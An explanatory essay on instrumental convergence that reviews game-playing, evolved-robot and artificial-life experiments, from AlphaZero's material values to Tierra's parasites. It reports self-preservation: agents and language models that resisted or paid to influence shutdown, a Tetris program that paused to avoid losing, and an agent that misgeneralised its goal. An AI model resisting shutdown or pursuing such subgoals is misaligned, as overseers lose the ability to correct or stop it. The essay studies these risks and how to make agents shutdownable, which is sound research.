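# What game AI and artificial life show about competence emerging from simple objectives

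## What a simple objective is, and what instrumental convergence claims

Researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life often specify only an objective, which is a score used to select or train an agent, and let an automatic process find behaviour that scores well. The objective can be as short as "win the game" or "drive fast and stay clear of the walls". The resulting behaviour is often much richer and can include skills that are not specified in the objective, such as returning to a battery charger or moving tools out of an opponent's reach.

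These results bear on a dispute in AI safety about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals will share subgoals such as survival, resources and power. If it holds for the AI systems people are now building, a system with a harmless purpose could still come to resist shutdown or gather influence. Simple games and simulated worlds are among the few places where one can observe whether a known objective produces such subgoals.

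### Three kinds of experiment

Evolutionary robotics, which took shape in the early 1990s, breeds robot control programs roughly as a farmer breeds livestock. Artificial life studies populations of small programs that copy themselves inside a computer and compete for memory and processor time. Many of these simulated worlds have no written objective, and a program spreads because it makes more copies of itself than its neighbours do. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a number called the reward that the agent receives at each step. Researchers usually test it on games, because their rules are exact and a computer can easily play millions of rounds.

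All three produce a policy, the learned rule that turns what an agent senses into what it does. All three also rely on selection in a broad sense, meaning that evolution or training keeps policies that score or survive well, whether or not those policies represent any goal.

### From a score to a policy

Suppose a neural network with a few dozen adjustable numbers steers a small wheeled robot. An experimenter starts with perhaps a hundred random sets of those numbers, each defining a different controller, and lets each controller drive the robot for a minute. A formula called the fitness function scores each drive, for example by multiplying average speed by distance from the walls. The experimenter copies the controllers with the highest scores, changes a few numbers in each copy at random, and runs the test again. After enough generations, the whole population descends from controllers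 that happened to score well. The controllers receive sensor readings but never their scores, which the experimenter uses only to choose which controllers to copy.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts one policy. *Diversifying AI* (2023) explains in its account of chess training that the learner isn't told which actions to take and has to discover which ones bring the most total reward. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

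AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess from that reward alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and no other chess knowledge. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move ($p$) and a forecast of the game's result ($v$). Training then runs in a loop.

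1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, a search procedure tries out continuations, guided by $p$ and $v$, and arrives at better move probabilities, $\pi$.
2. At the end of the game the rules supply the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or 1.
3. The training algorithm nudges the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to lower the quantity $(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the real result, the second as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.
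4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

AlphaZero began with random parameters and random moves, and it learned chess through self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. After 700,000 parameter updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and lost none. Because every improvement also strengthens the opponent, self-play can create an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard problems that competing learners create for each other.

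Learning can be slow when the reward arrives only at the end of a game. To speed it up, designers sometimes use a shaped reward, which adds terms for intermediate steps they think useful, such as a point for every captured piece. AlphaZero's reward had no such terms.

An agent shaped by a score is not necessarily trying to raise that score, because selection keeps any policy that does well in the situations that come up during training, however it works internally. An agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, can therefore differ from the objective that shaped it. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a small example from 2022. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to collect keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys and opening chests had presumably gone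 together during training, so pursuing either one would have earned reward. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a similar example from human evolution. It notes that people are curious for curiosity's sake, although natural selection favoured curiosity only because it helped our ancestors reproduce.

Selection also differs from pursuing a goal in that it works from what has already succeeded, while an agent with a goal and a model of the world can act on what would succeed in a situation it has never met. In a talk from March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro observed that evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit. An AI that examined its own design could consider weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

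The line between having a goal and not having one is not always sharp. AlphaZero is closer to having a goal than an evolved robot is, because its engineers built it to predict the result of the game and to favour moves that lead to a better predicted result. A robot controller made of a few dozen numbers has no comparable part.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The thesis in its present form goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro listed tendencies to expect in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Such systems would model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, and guard whatever they use to measure success. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning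 that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The standard illustration is a chess robot, imagined in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to obtain both, including by theft if that would work. It would also resist being made to value draughts, because the new goal would lead it to play less chess. Each of these is an instrumental subgoal, meaning a goal pursued only because it helps to achieve another.

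The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of realizing its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The paper proposes five such values and qualifies each one.

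| Proposed subgoal | Why it would serve most final goals | Where Bostrom expects it to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little use for any particular copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | A future self will serve today's goal only if it still has that goal | An agent may change its goals to make its promises credible, or to save storage |
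| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice may be available, or thinking may cost more than it returns |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same inputs | New tools cost something to obtain, learn and fit in |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and time can serve almost any project | Gathering may be too expensive, or rivals of similar power may stand in the way |

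The last entry matters here because players in competitive games normally face rivals of similar power. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns broad kinds of outcome. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) compare this to chess. Someone playing a much stronger program cannot predict its next move but can predict with great confidence that it will win. They argue that one could likewise expect a capable agent to preserve itself and amass resources without knowing how it would do so.

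Thorstad, who thinks the leading arguments for the instrumental convergence thesis establish too little to support fears of human disempowerment, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The weaker claim, goal realization, is that certain subgoals would help to achieve a wide range of final goals. The stronger claim, goal pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will in fact pursue those subgoals. An agent with several goals may decline a subgoal that serves one of them. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

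There is a second gap even for agents without scruples, because a subgoal can be more useful than doing nothing and still be a poor choice. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by buying a plane ticket from one seller for $20,000 or from another for $400. The expensive ticket would get the traveller there, but that is no reason to expect anyone to buy it. To predict that agents will adopt a strategy, we have to believe that they have no better alternative.

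Experiments with evolved and trained agents can support goal realization more directly than goal pursuit. If selection repeatedly produces agents that hoard a resource, hoarding probably helped the score in that world, which is a local instance of goal realization. The hoarding also looks like goal pursuit, but Bostrom's argument concerns an agent that recognizes its instrumental reasons, and recognizes them more reliably the more intelligent it is. An agent can hoard without recognizing any such reason. Arbital allows for this other route: if programmers add computing power and the system then does better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the extra power, and the result could resemble deliberate resource-seeking. So an experiment can show that selection produces a convergent behaviour without showing whether the agent would work out the same behaviour in a new environment.

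### What AlphaZero learned about its queen

Beginners learn that a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Players call the total "material", but the rules of chess award nothing for it. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat had point values for the pieces in its evaluation formula, which explains why it protected its queen. AlphaZero had no such values, and its reward depended only on the result of the game.

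AlphaZero acquired piece values very similar to the conventional ones in chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimates them from the outcomes of AlphaZero's games against itself. By this estimate, a knight is worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5.

Nothing in the mechanism is specific to queens. Players who lose a queen for nothing usually lose the game. The training algorithm moves the forecast $v$ towards actual results, so $v$ comes to drop when the queen is lost. The search avoids moves that lower $v$, so the program appears to guard its queen.

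McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, traced when the network learned chess concepts by saving copies of it at intervals over a million training steps. For each copy, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's forecast of the game's result from the difference between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They used 100,000 positions to fit the formula and another 30,000 to test it. The formula's weights, which show how much each piece counts, settled close to the conventional values after about 128,000 steps. A second formula used broader ideas from chess theory. In this formula, material mattered first, and the network learned most of material's importance between steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and piece mobility began to count from about step 32,000.

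The network then became more likely to give up pieces. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, looked at random samples of 100 games between successive copies before seeing any of the numerical results. The copy from step 16,000 judged material crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. The copy from step 32,000 judged material soundly but underestimated the attacks of the copy from step 64,000, which sacrificed material for long-term gain. By step 128,000, the network could often tell which of these sacrifices would fail, take the material, defend, and win. ChessBase, a chess news site, similarly summarizes the numerical findings as showing that material matters early in training and then matters less as subtler considerations become more important. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the finished program still sacrificed material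 early in a game for advantages that came much later.

The chess program treats its queen as we would expect if keeping it were an instrumental subgoal. Keeping the queen usually helps the program win, so it usually does, but it gives up the queen when it forecasts a better result from doing so. An observer who inferred from the usual behaviour that the program had a separate drive to protect the queen would wrongly predict that it would refuse a sacrifice that leads to checkmate, a point Arbital makes about pawns.

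Omohundro's chess robot example assumes that the robot can perceive and affect the world outside the game. AlphaZero receives board positions and can respond only with chess moves, so it cannot perceive or affect electricity, operators or bank accounts. Its convergent subgoals are therefore chess subgoals. An experiment can reveal a tendency towards self-preservation or theft only if its environment contains something to preserve or steal.

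### Four questions to ask of each case

A behaviour is evidence of what simple objectives produce only if the designer left it out of the objective. If a designer rewards agents for collecting food, their collecting food is no evidence that simple objectives lead to resource-seeking. AlphaZero passes this test for valuing material, because material was not part of its objective, but Stockfish fails it. Shaped rewards make the test harder to apply, because an extra term may reward a behaviour indirectly. The design of the world or the choice of sensors may do the same.

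An agent that pursues something only as a means should stop when doing so no longer serves its objective. If it continues, it may have acquired a habit, or it may have come to pursue the former means for its own sake, like the agent that gathered keys and ignored chests. Even the chess example is less clear on this point than AlphaZero's sacrifices suggest.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine trained by AlphaZero's method. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined its network without the search that normally accompanies it. The network processes a position in 15 layers, and they worked out which move it would choose if it stopped at any given layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output dropped it. The same criteria selected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Of the dropped solutions, 87.3%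 involved a sacrifice, and the network replaced 68.3% with a quiet move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own forecast was better for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. Pushing the network's internal activity away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions.

So the network had learned a caution that serves well in most positions but could override the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues show that the network's training target would put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the objective is not at fault. The finding concerns the network alone. The complete engine can use search to correct the network, but many of the agents in other experiments have no search.

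Instrumental convergence is a claim about many final goals, so a behaviour that appears under a single objective cannot establish it. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* provides a very small test, finding similar piece values in a version of chess where stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win. This changes the win condition only slightly. In losing chess, an old variant in which the first player to run out of pieces wins, hoarding material would make winning harder. Material is convergent across games that resemble ordinary chess, and any claim of convergence should likewise state the range of goals it covers.

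Watching an agent's behaviour rarely shows whether it represents the goal or whether selection merely favoured the behaviour, because a rule of thumb and a plan can produce the same move. To tell, researchers have to look inside the agent or put it in situations where the rule and the plan would lead to different moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's internal activity, again using the network without its search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced the network's internal activity at one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much the probability it gave the winning move fell. Replacing the activity at the square where the player's next move after the winning one would land had, on average, an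 effect large enough to cut a 50% probability for the winning move to about 13%. Even the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had far less effect. A simple formula applied to the internal activity could also identify that later move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the result to positions up to seven moves ahead and to several alternative lines of play, though the extent of the look-ahead varied considerably with the position.

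This is good evidence that training on game results can produce something like planning inside a network. It is better evidence than McGrath and colleagues had for AlphaZero, since their formulas show only that the network's activity correlates with a human concept, as they note. But a network that plans may not play the move it planned. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the puzzles whose solutions Leela had dropped, they found that look-ahead was working there too, and that the network had represented the winning continuation but then played a safer move.

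## Self-maintenance that nobody rewarded

Self-preservation is the first of Bostrom's convergent subgoals, and an early experiment produced something like it in an agent far simpler than AlphaZero or Leela. Floreano and Mondada's *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) describes a small robot that evolved to drive back to its battery charger before it ran out of power, although the fitness function had no term for the charger or the battery.

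### The robot and its charger

The robot, a Khepera, was a two-wheeled disc 55 mm across. Floreano and Mondada put it in a dark 40 by 45 cm arena with a small tower of lamps in one corner. They painted the floor under the tower black to represent a charger, and the robot's battery instantly recharged to full whenever it crossed the black patch. The battery was simulated, because waiting for the real one to drain and recharge would have stretched the experiment from ten days to about six years.

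The controller was a neural network with 102 adjustable numbers. It received eight readings of the distance to nearby objects, two of ambient light, one of floor brightness and one of battery level. These passed through five internal units to two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The internal units also received their own previous activity, which gave the network a short memory.

At each step the robot earned

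$$\Phi = V(1 - i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels and $i$ is the reading of the proximity sensor with the highest activity, both between 0 and 1. A robot could do reasonably well by spinning quickly in one place far from the walls.

The robot started each run with a full battery, enough for 50 steps or about 20 seconds. The run ended when the battery went flat, but recharging could extend it to up to 150 steps. The robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. After each run, the experimenters added up the points and divided by 150, however long the run had lasted. They tested 100 controllers per generation, one after another on the same physical robot, for 240 generations.

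The best controller of the last generation drove the robot around at nearly full speed and returned it to the charger with about a tenth of the charge left, enough for roughly five more steps. The robot then turned and left at once. *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, a follow-up by Floreano, reports that the robot arrived with only about 2% of its charge left, enough for a single step.

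Floreano and Mondada then placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger, first with a full battery and then with enough charge for at most six steps. It avoided the charger when the battery was full and drove straight to it when the battery was low, as we would expect if it pursued charging only as a means. It behaved this way because time at the charger scored no points and was wasted unless the battery needed charging.

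One of the five internal units seemed to track the need to recharge. Its activity stayed low, apart from brief changes after turns, until the battery reached a critical level, and then climbed until the robot arrived at the charger. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and heading, so it may have helped with steering too. This evidence is correlational, because Floreano and Mondada did not report switching off that unit alone. When they turned off the lamps in another test, the robot drove much as usual at first, but spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, probably searching for the light.

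They describe finding the charger and returning in time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". Floreano's later tests suggest that the robot had merely learned to approach a light when its battery was low, which worked only while the light marked the charger. When the experimenter disabled recharging, the robot drove to the patch and explored it until its power ran out. When the experimenter moved the lamps to another corner but left the charger in place, the robot went to the lamps and again ran out of power.

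The population could adapt to a change in the lamps' position, although an individual robot could not. Floreano continued the evolutionary run with the lamps in each of the other three corners. It took at most 20 generations to produce a controller as good as the original, which had taken 240. Recharging was still useful after the change, so selection favored controllers that did it in a new way.

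### Why recharging paid

The fitness function didn't need a term for the charger because recharging lengthened the run. Floreano and Mondada do not work through the arithmetic, but it follows from their rules. Let $f$ be the average number of points a robot earns per step away from the charger. A robot that never recharges earns $f$ per step for 50 steps, so its final score is $50f/150$, or $f/3$. A robot that recharges often enough to reach the 150-step cap, and spends 10 of those steps at the charger, earns $f$ per step for 140 steps and scores about $0.93f$.

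The result depends on dividing by a fixed number. If the experimenters had divided by the number of steps each robot ran, the robots would have gained nothing by recharging.

| How the score is calculated | Never recharges | Recharges until the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total points divided by 150 | $50f/150 \approx 0.33f$ | $140f/150 \approx 0.93f$ |
| Total points divided by steps run | $50f/50 = f$ | $140f/150 \approx 0.93f$ |

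With the fixed divisor, a robot that recharged could outscore one that didn't while earning only slightly more than a third as many points per step. With the other divisor, time on the patch would only lower a robot's score, so selection would slightly favour robots that never went there.

Selection therefore favours survival as a means to a higher score only when the score accumulates over a life that the agent can lengthen and the extra steps add to it. If the agent loses points at every step, the shortest run has the best total. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which an agent heads for a "death" state that it can never leave.

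The same condition applies to reinforcement learning, but discounting complicates it. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. An agent that earns $r$ per step for $T$ steps has a discounted total of $r(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, extending a run from 50 steps to 150 roughly doubles the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same extension adds about half a percent, so the agent has almost no incentive to prolong its run.

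Even when survival raises the score, the search may not find a way to survive. In the open arena, a robot that crossed the patch by accident could gain up to 50 extra steps, and so up to another $f/3$, which let selection improve on lucky crossings. When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot never learned to reach the charger regularly. When they added the obstacles only after the robot had learned to recharge, the best controllers could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions after almost 1,000 hours. Recharging would still have raised the score, so this is a small example of goal realization without goal pursuit.

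Floreano and Mondada also suggested dropping the fitness function and copying whichever robots lasted longest, which is similar to how selection works among digital organisms in artificial life.

### Pausing Tetris to avoid losing

A program that looks ahead can avoid the end of a game without having evolved to survive. Murphy (2013) built such a program for Nintendo games and described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. The program is real, although the paper appeared on 1 April in the proceedings of a humorous conference.

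Murphy's program derived an objective for each game from a short recording of Murphy playing. It examined the console's 2,048 bytes of memory during the recording and found groups of memory locations whose values tended to rise. These might hold the score, the level or a character's position. The program treated further rises as progress. To choose its next move, it saved the state of the game and tried 40 possible sequences of button presses, each lasting between about one and 13 seconds. It committed to the next sixth of a second of play that led to the best results, then searched again.

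The program played Tetris very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points immediately, so it stacked pieces quickly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. It could pause because Murphy had pressed the same button to get through the opening menus.

The objective had no term for losing, but in the program's trial runs, pausing scored better on its measures of progress. Murphy suggests a reason when discussing similar behaviour in another game, Bubble Bobble. Some memory locations keep counting up during a pause, including the one that tracks the music, so a paused game probably registers as modest progress.

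Orseau and Armstrong, whose work on interruption comes next, cite this as an agent that learned to pause. However, the program found the pause by planning, searching ahead during play, and training had not reinforced pausing. Its behavior is therefore closer than the Khepera's to the reasoning in Bostrom's argument, although the program had no general idea of survival.

Its behaviour in other games shows how narrow the tendency was. In Bubble Bobble it wasted its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where the character restarts. On its last life it became careful, and when the position looked bad it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until the search found a promising continuation. It then resumed and killed three monsters. In Pac-Man it skilfully dodged the ghosts while there were dots nearby. Once the remaining dots were too far away for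 any of its trial runs to reach, it ran into the ghosts and died with 13 dots left.

Murphy's program fits the lesson from the Khepera if we count only the losses that occur within the period an agent plans over. Murphy notes that the program could avoid death properly only if its longest trial runs outlasted the interval between Mario's death and reappearance. The game's memory changes little until Mario reappears, so the program would not detect the loss in a shorter run.

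### Learning from interruption

Even a brief shutdown can affect what a robot learns, because the robot loses reward in the meantime. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 1 for bringing in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing. Outdoor work then earns at most 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

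An agent that correctly accounts for interruptions can have good reason to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. One policy earns 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator may force an action that earns 0. Another earns 0.9 per step and never enters that state. Without interruptions, the first policy has a total discounted reward of 2 and the second 1.8. Once the chance of interruption reaches one half, the first policy's total falls below 1.75, so the agent does better with the second.

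The proposed remedy first treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. When the operator presses the button, a second policy takes control and may, for example, stop the robot. The learning algorithm then processes the stop as if the robot had chosen it. Whether this distorts what the robot learns depends on the algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward they expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, they adjust the table entry towards a target:

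$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the new state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if the operator forced it. Suppose carrying on from $s'$ is worth 1, halting there is worth 0, and the operator forces a halt half the time. Q-learning's estimate for $s'$ stays at 1, but Sarsa's settles at around 0.5, which gives the agent a reason to avoid $s'$.

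Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property in a finite world where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also keep trying every action, so interruptions cannot be certain early in training. Sarsa lacks the property, but a simple modification adds it.

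They also prove that an ideal learner, which no real computer could run, can be safely interruptible in deterministic worlds. They present this as a counterexample to the concern, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

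An experimental test followed in 2017 with *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments by Leike and colleagues. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), an agent trained on the Gridworlds interruption task with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, learned to resist it. Two algorithms in one small world are limited evidence, but the result fits Orseau and Armstrong's prediction. Both agents faced the same task, so the result also shows that the reward alone does not determine whether an agent resists shutdown.

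Thornley and colleagues point out two limits of safe interruptibility. It does not work with policy-gradient methods such as A2C. It also guarantees only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still acquire a tendency to resist shutdown that appears only in new situations. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests generalized wrongly in a similar way.

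### Making a longer run worth no more

Dividing the Khepera's score by the number of steps it ran would have removed the advantage of recharging. Thornley and colleagues use a similar division to remove the advantage of delaying shutdown. Their agents move around small grids and collect coins. Each grid has a button that postpones shutdown, so an agent can choose between a short run and a long one. They want an agent that is neutral about how long its run lasts but collects as many coins as it can in the time it has.

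The agent goes through the same grid many times. On run number $i$, the reward for a coin worth $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the greatest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by $m$ means that a perfect short run and a perfect long run earn the same before the first factor is applied. In that factor, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent has no memory of its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing at random, and Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward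 choose each length equally often.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on grids that were not used in training. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that chooses both equally often. The agents scored 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75, so these agents were some way from indifferent. But they collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available in the length they chose than agents with an ordinary reward did. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

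Some language models have resisted shutdown in other researchers' artificial tests. The team also trained language models on written versions of the grids, because they think future agents are likely to be language models trained further by reinforcement learning. A trained model scored 0.96 for neutrality. A post about the research, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a harder test, unlike the training, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These reductions are substantial, but both models still had a considerable chance of paying.

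Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents sacrifice performance and that the researchers' measure of usefulness does not capture the loss. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, for example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects an average of 3. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, and the measure would still show no loss.

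Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of all coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reject it as a target because an agent that maximized it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that whether this loss of usefulness is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, and thinks existing arguments have not established that likelihood.

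Outside these grids, an agent can rarely guarantee how long its run will last. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that, under further conditions, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths will not choose at random in such cases. It will act roughly as if it could not influence its chance of being shut down at each moment, so it will not give anything up to change that chance.

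Applying this rule to the Khepera could remove useful self-maintenance along with resistance to shutdown. The robot gives up a few steps of reward to reach the charger, and gains only a longer run. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot would have no reason to make the trip. To preserve recharging, its designers would have to count only a human decision to switch it off as shutdown, and treat a flat battery as time without reward.

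## Taking resources from others, with and without a reward

The Khepera was alone in its arena, so its trips to the charger took nothing from anyone else. Resource acquisition, another of Bostrom's convergent subgoals, is more worrying when another agent already has the resources. Artificial life has produced programs that take resources from others in worlds with no written objective. Reinforcement learning has produced agents that attack their rivals when the designer rewarded only collecting apples. The behaviour looks much the same in both cases but supports different conclusions about instrumental convergence.

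### Borrowed copying code in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its memory held about 60,000 instructions. Ray began each run with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The program located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory that long, and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own share of processor time. Once programs filled 80% of the memory, the system began deleting them, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. Random changes to the code made the programs vary.

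Ray wrote no fitness function. A type of program became common if it made copies faster than the system deleted them.

Two features of the design made exploitation possible. A program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run code anywhere. Programs also jumped by searching the surrounding memory for a matching pattern of markers, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, rather than by using numbered addresses. In the original program, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying procedure and 1110 marked the end of the program.

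A single flipped bit could turn the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying procedure. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but if a complete program lay nearby, their search for a copying procedure found the neighbour's, and they used it to copy themselves. Ray called these short programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

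The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for memory and processor time. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the two populations rose and fell in cycles. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying code, so they made errors and the system deleted them. The hosts then recovered.

Later hosts took something more valuable from the parasites, their processor time. One of these hosts was 80 instructions long, like the original program, but differed from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this host's copying procedure, control never returned to the parasite. The parasite's processor then ran the code the host used to measure itself, which replaced the parasite's stored location and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the host. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites,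 and they drove the parasites to extinction.

| Length in instructions | How the program reproduced |
|---|---|
| 80 | Used its own copying procedure (the handwritten original) |
| 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying procedure |
| 79 | Copied itself and resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Got round the resistance of the 79-instruction hosts |
| 80, with 19 changed | Copied itself and took over the processor time of parasites |
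| 61 | Reproduced only next to similar programs, which passed control to one another |
| 27 | Sat between cooperating programs and captured control as it passed |

This arms race took about a billion executed instructions. Selection also made programs more efficient. The shortest program Ray found had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the original. But much of the evolution consisted of new ways for programs to exploit each other, none of which Ray had programmed. The design did help the parasites somewhat, because Ray studied these relationships in detail only in runs where the rules for sharing processor time favoured short programs.

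### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In its programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are commands. In each round, or epoch, the system joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite its own code, and then split the pair back into two strings.

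The number of strings never changed, so a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner and taking its memory. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs.

The team checked whether these self-copying programs were already present in the random starting strings. A self-copier present at the start would have had time to spread within 128 epochs, but only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover that early. When the team planted one working self-copier among the random strings, 22% of runs showed a takeover in the same time. Removing random mutation and fixing the order of the pairings raised the share of long runs with a takeover to about 50%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

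Later work by an overlapping team has weakened that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognizes a self-copier directly, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. The original system went through an average of about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but only 94,000 when the team adjusted the draw so that about half the bytes were commands. Random mutation with the same adjustment also beat the original system, even when it changed only one byte in 200 at each step.

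Interaction between programs is thus not an especially good way to find self-copiers, but self-copiers need it to spread, because they spread by overwriting other programs. In another test, Knierim and colleagues blocked most of the steps that combine copied fragments into longer ones. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over.

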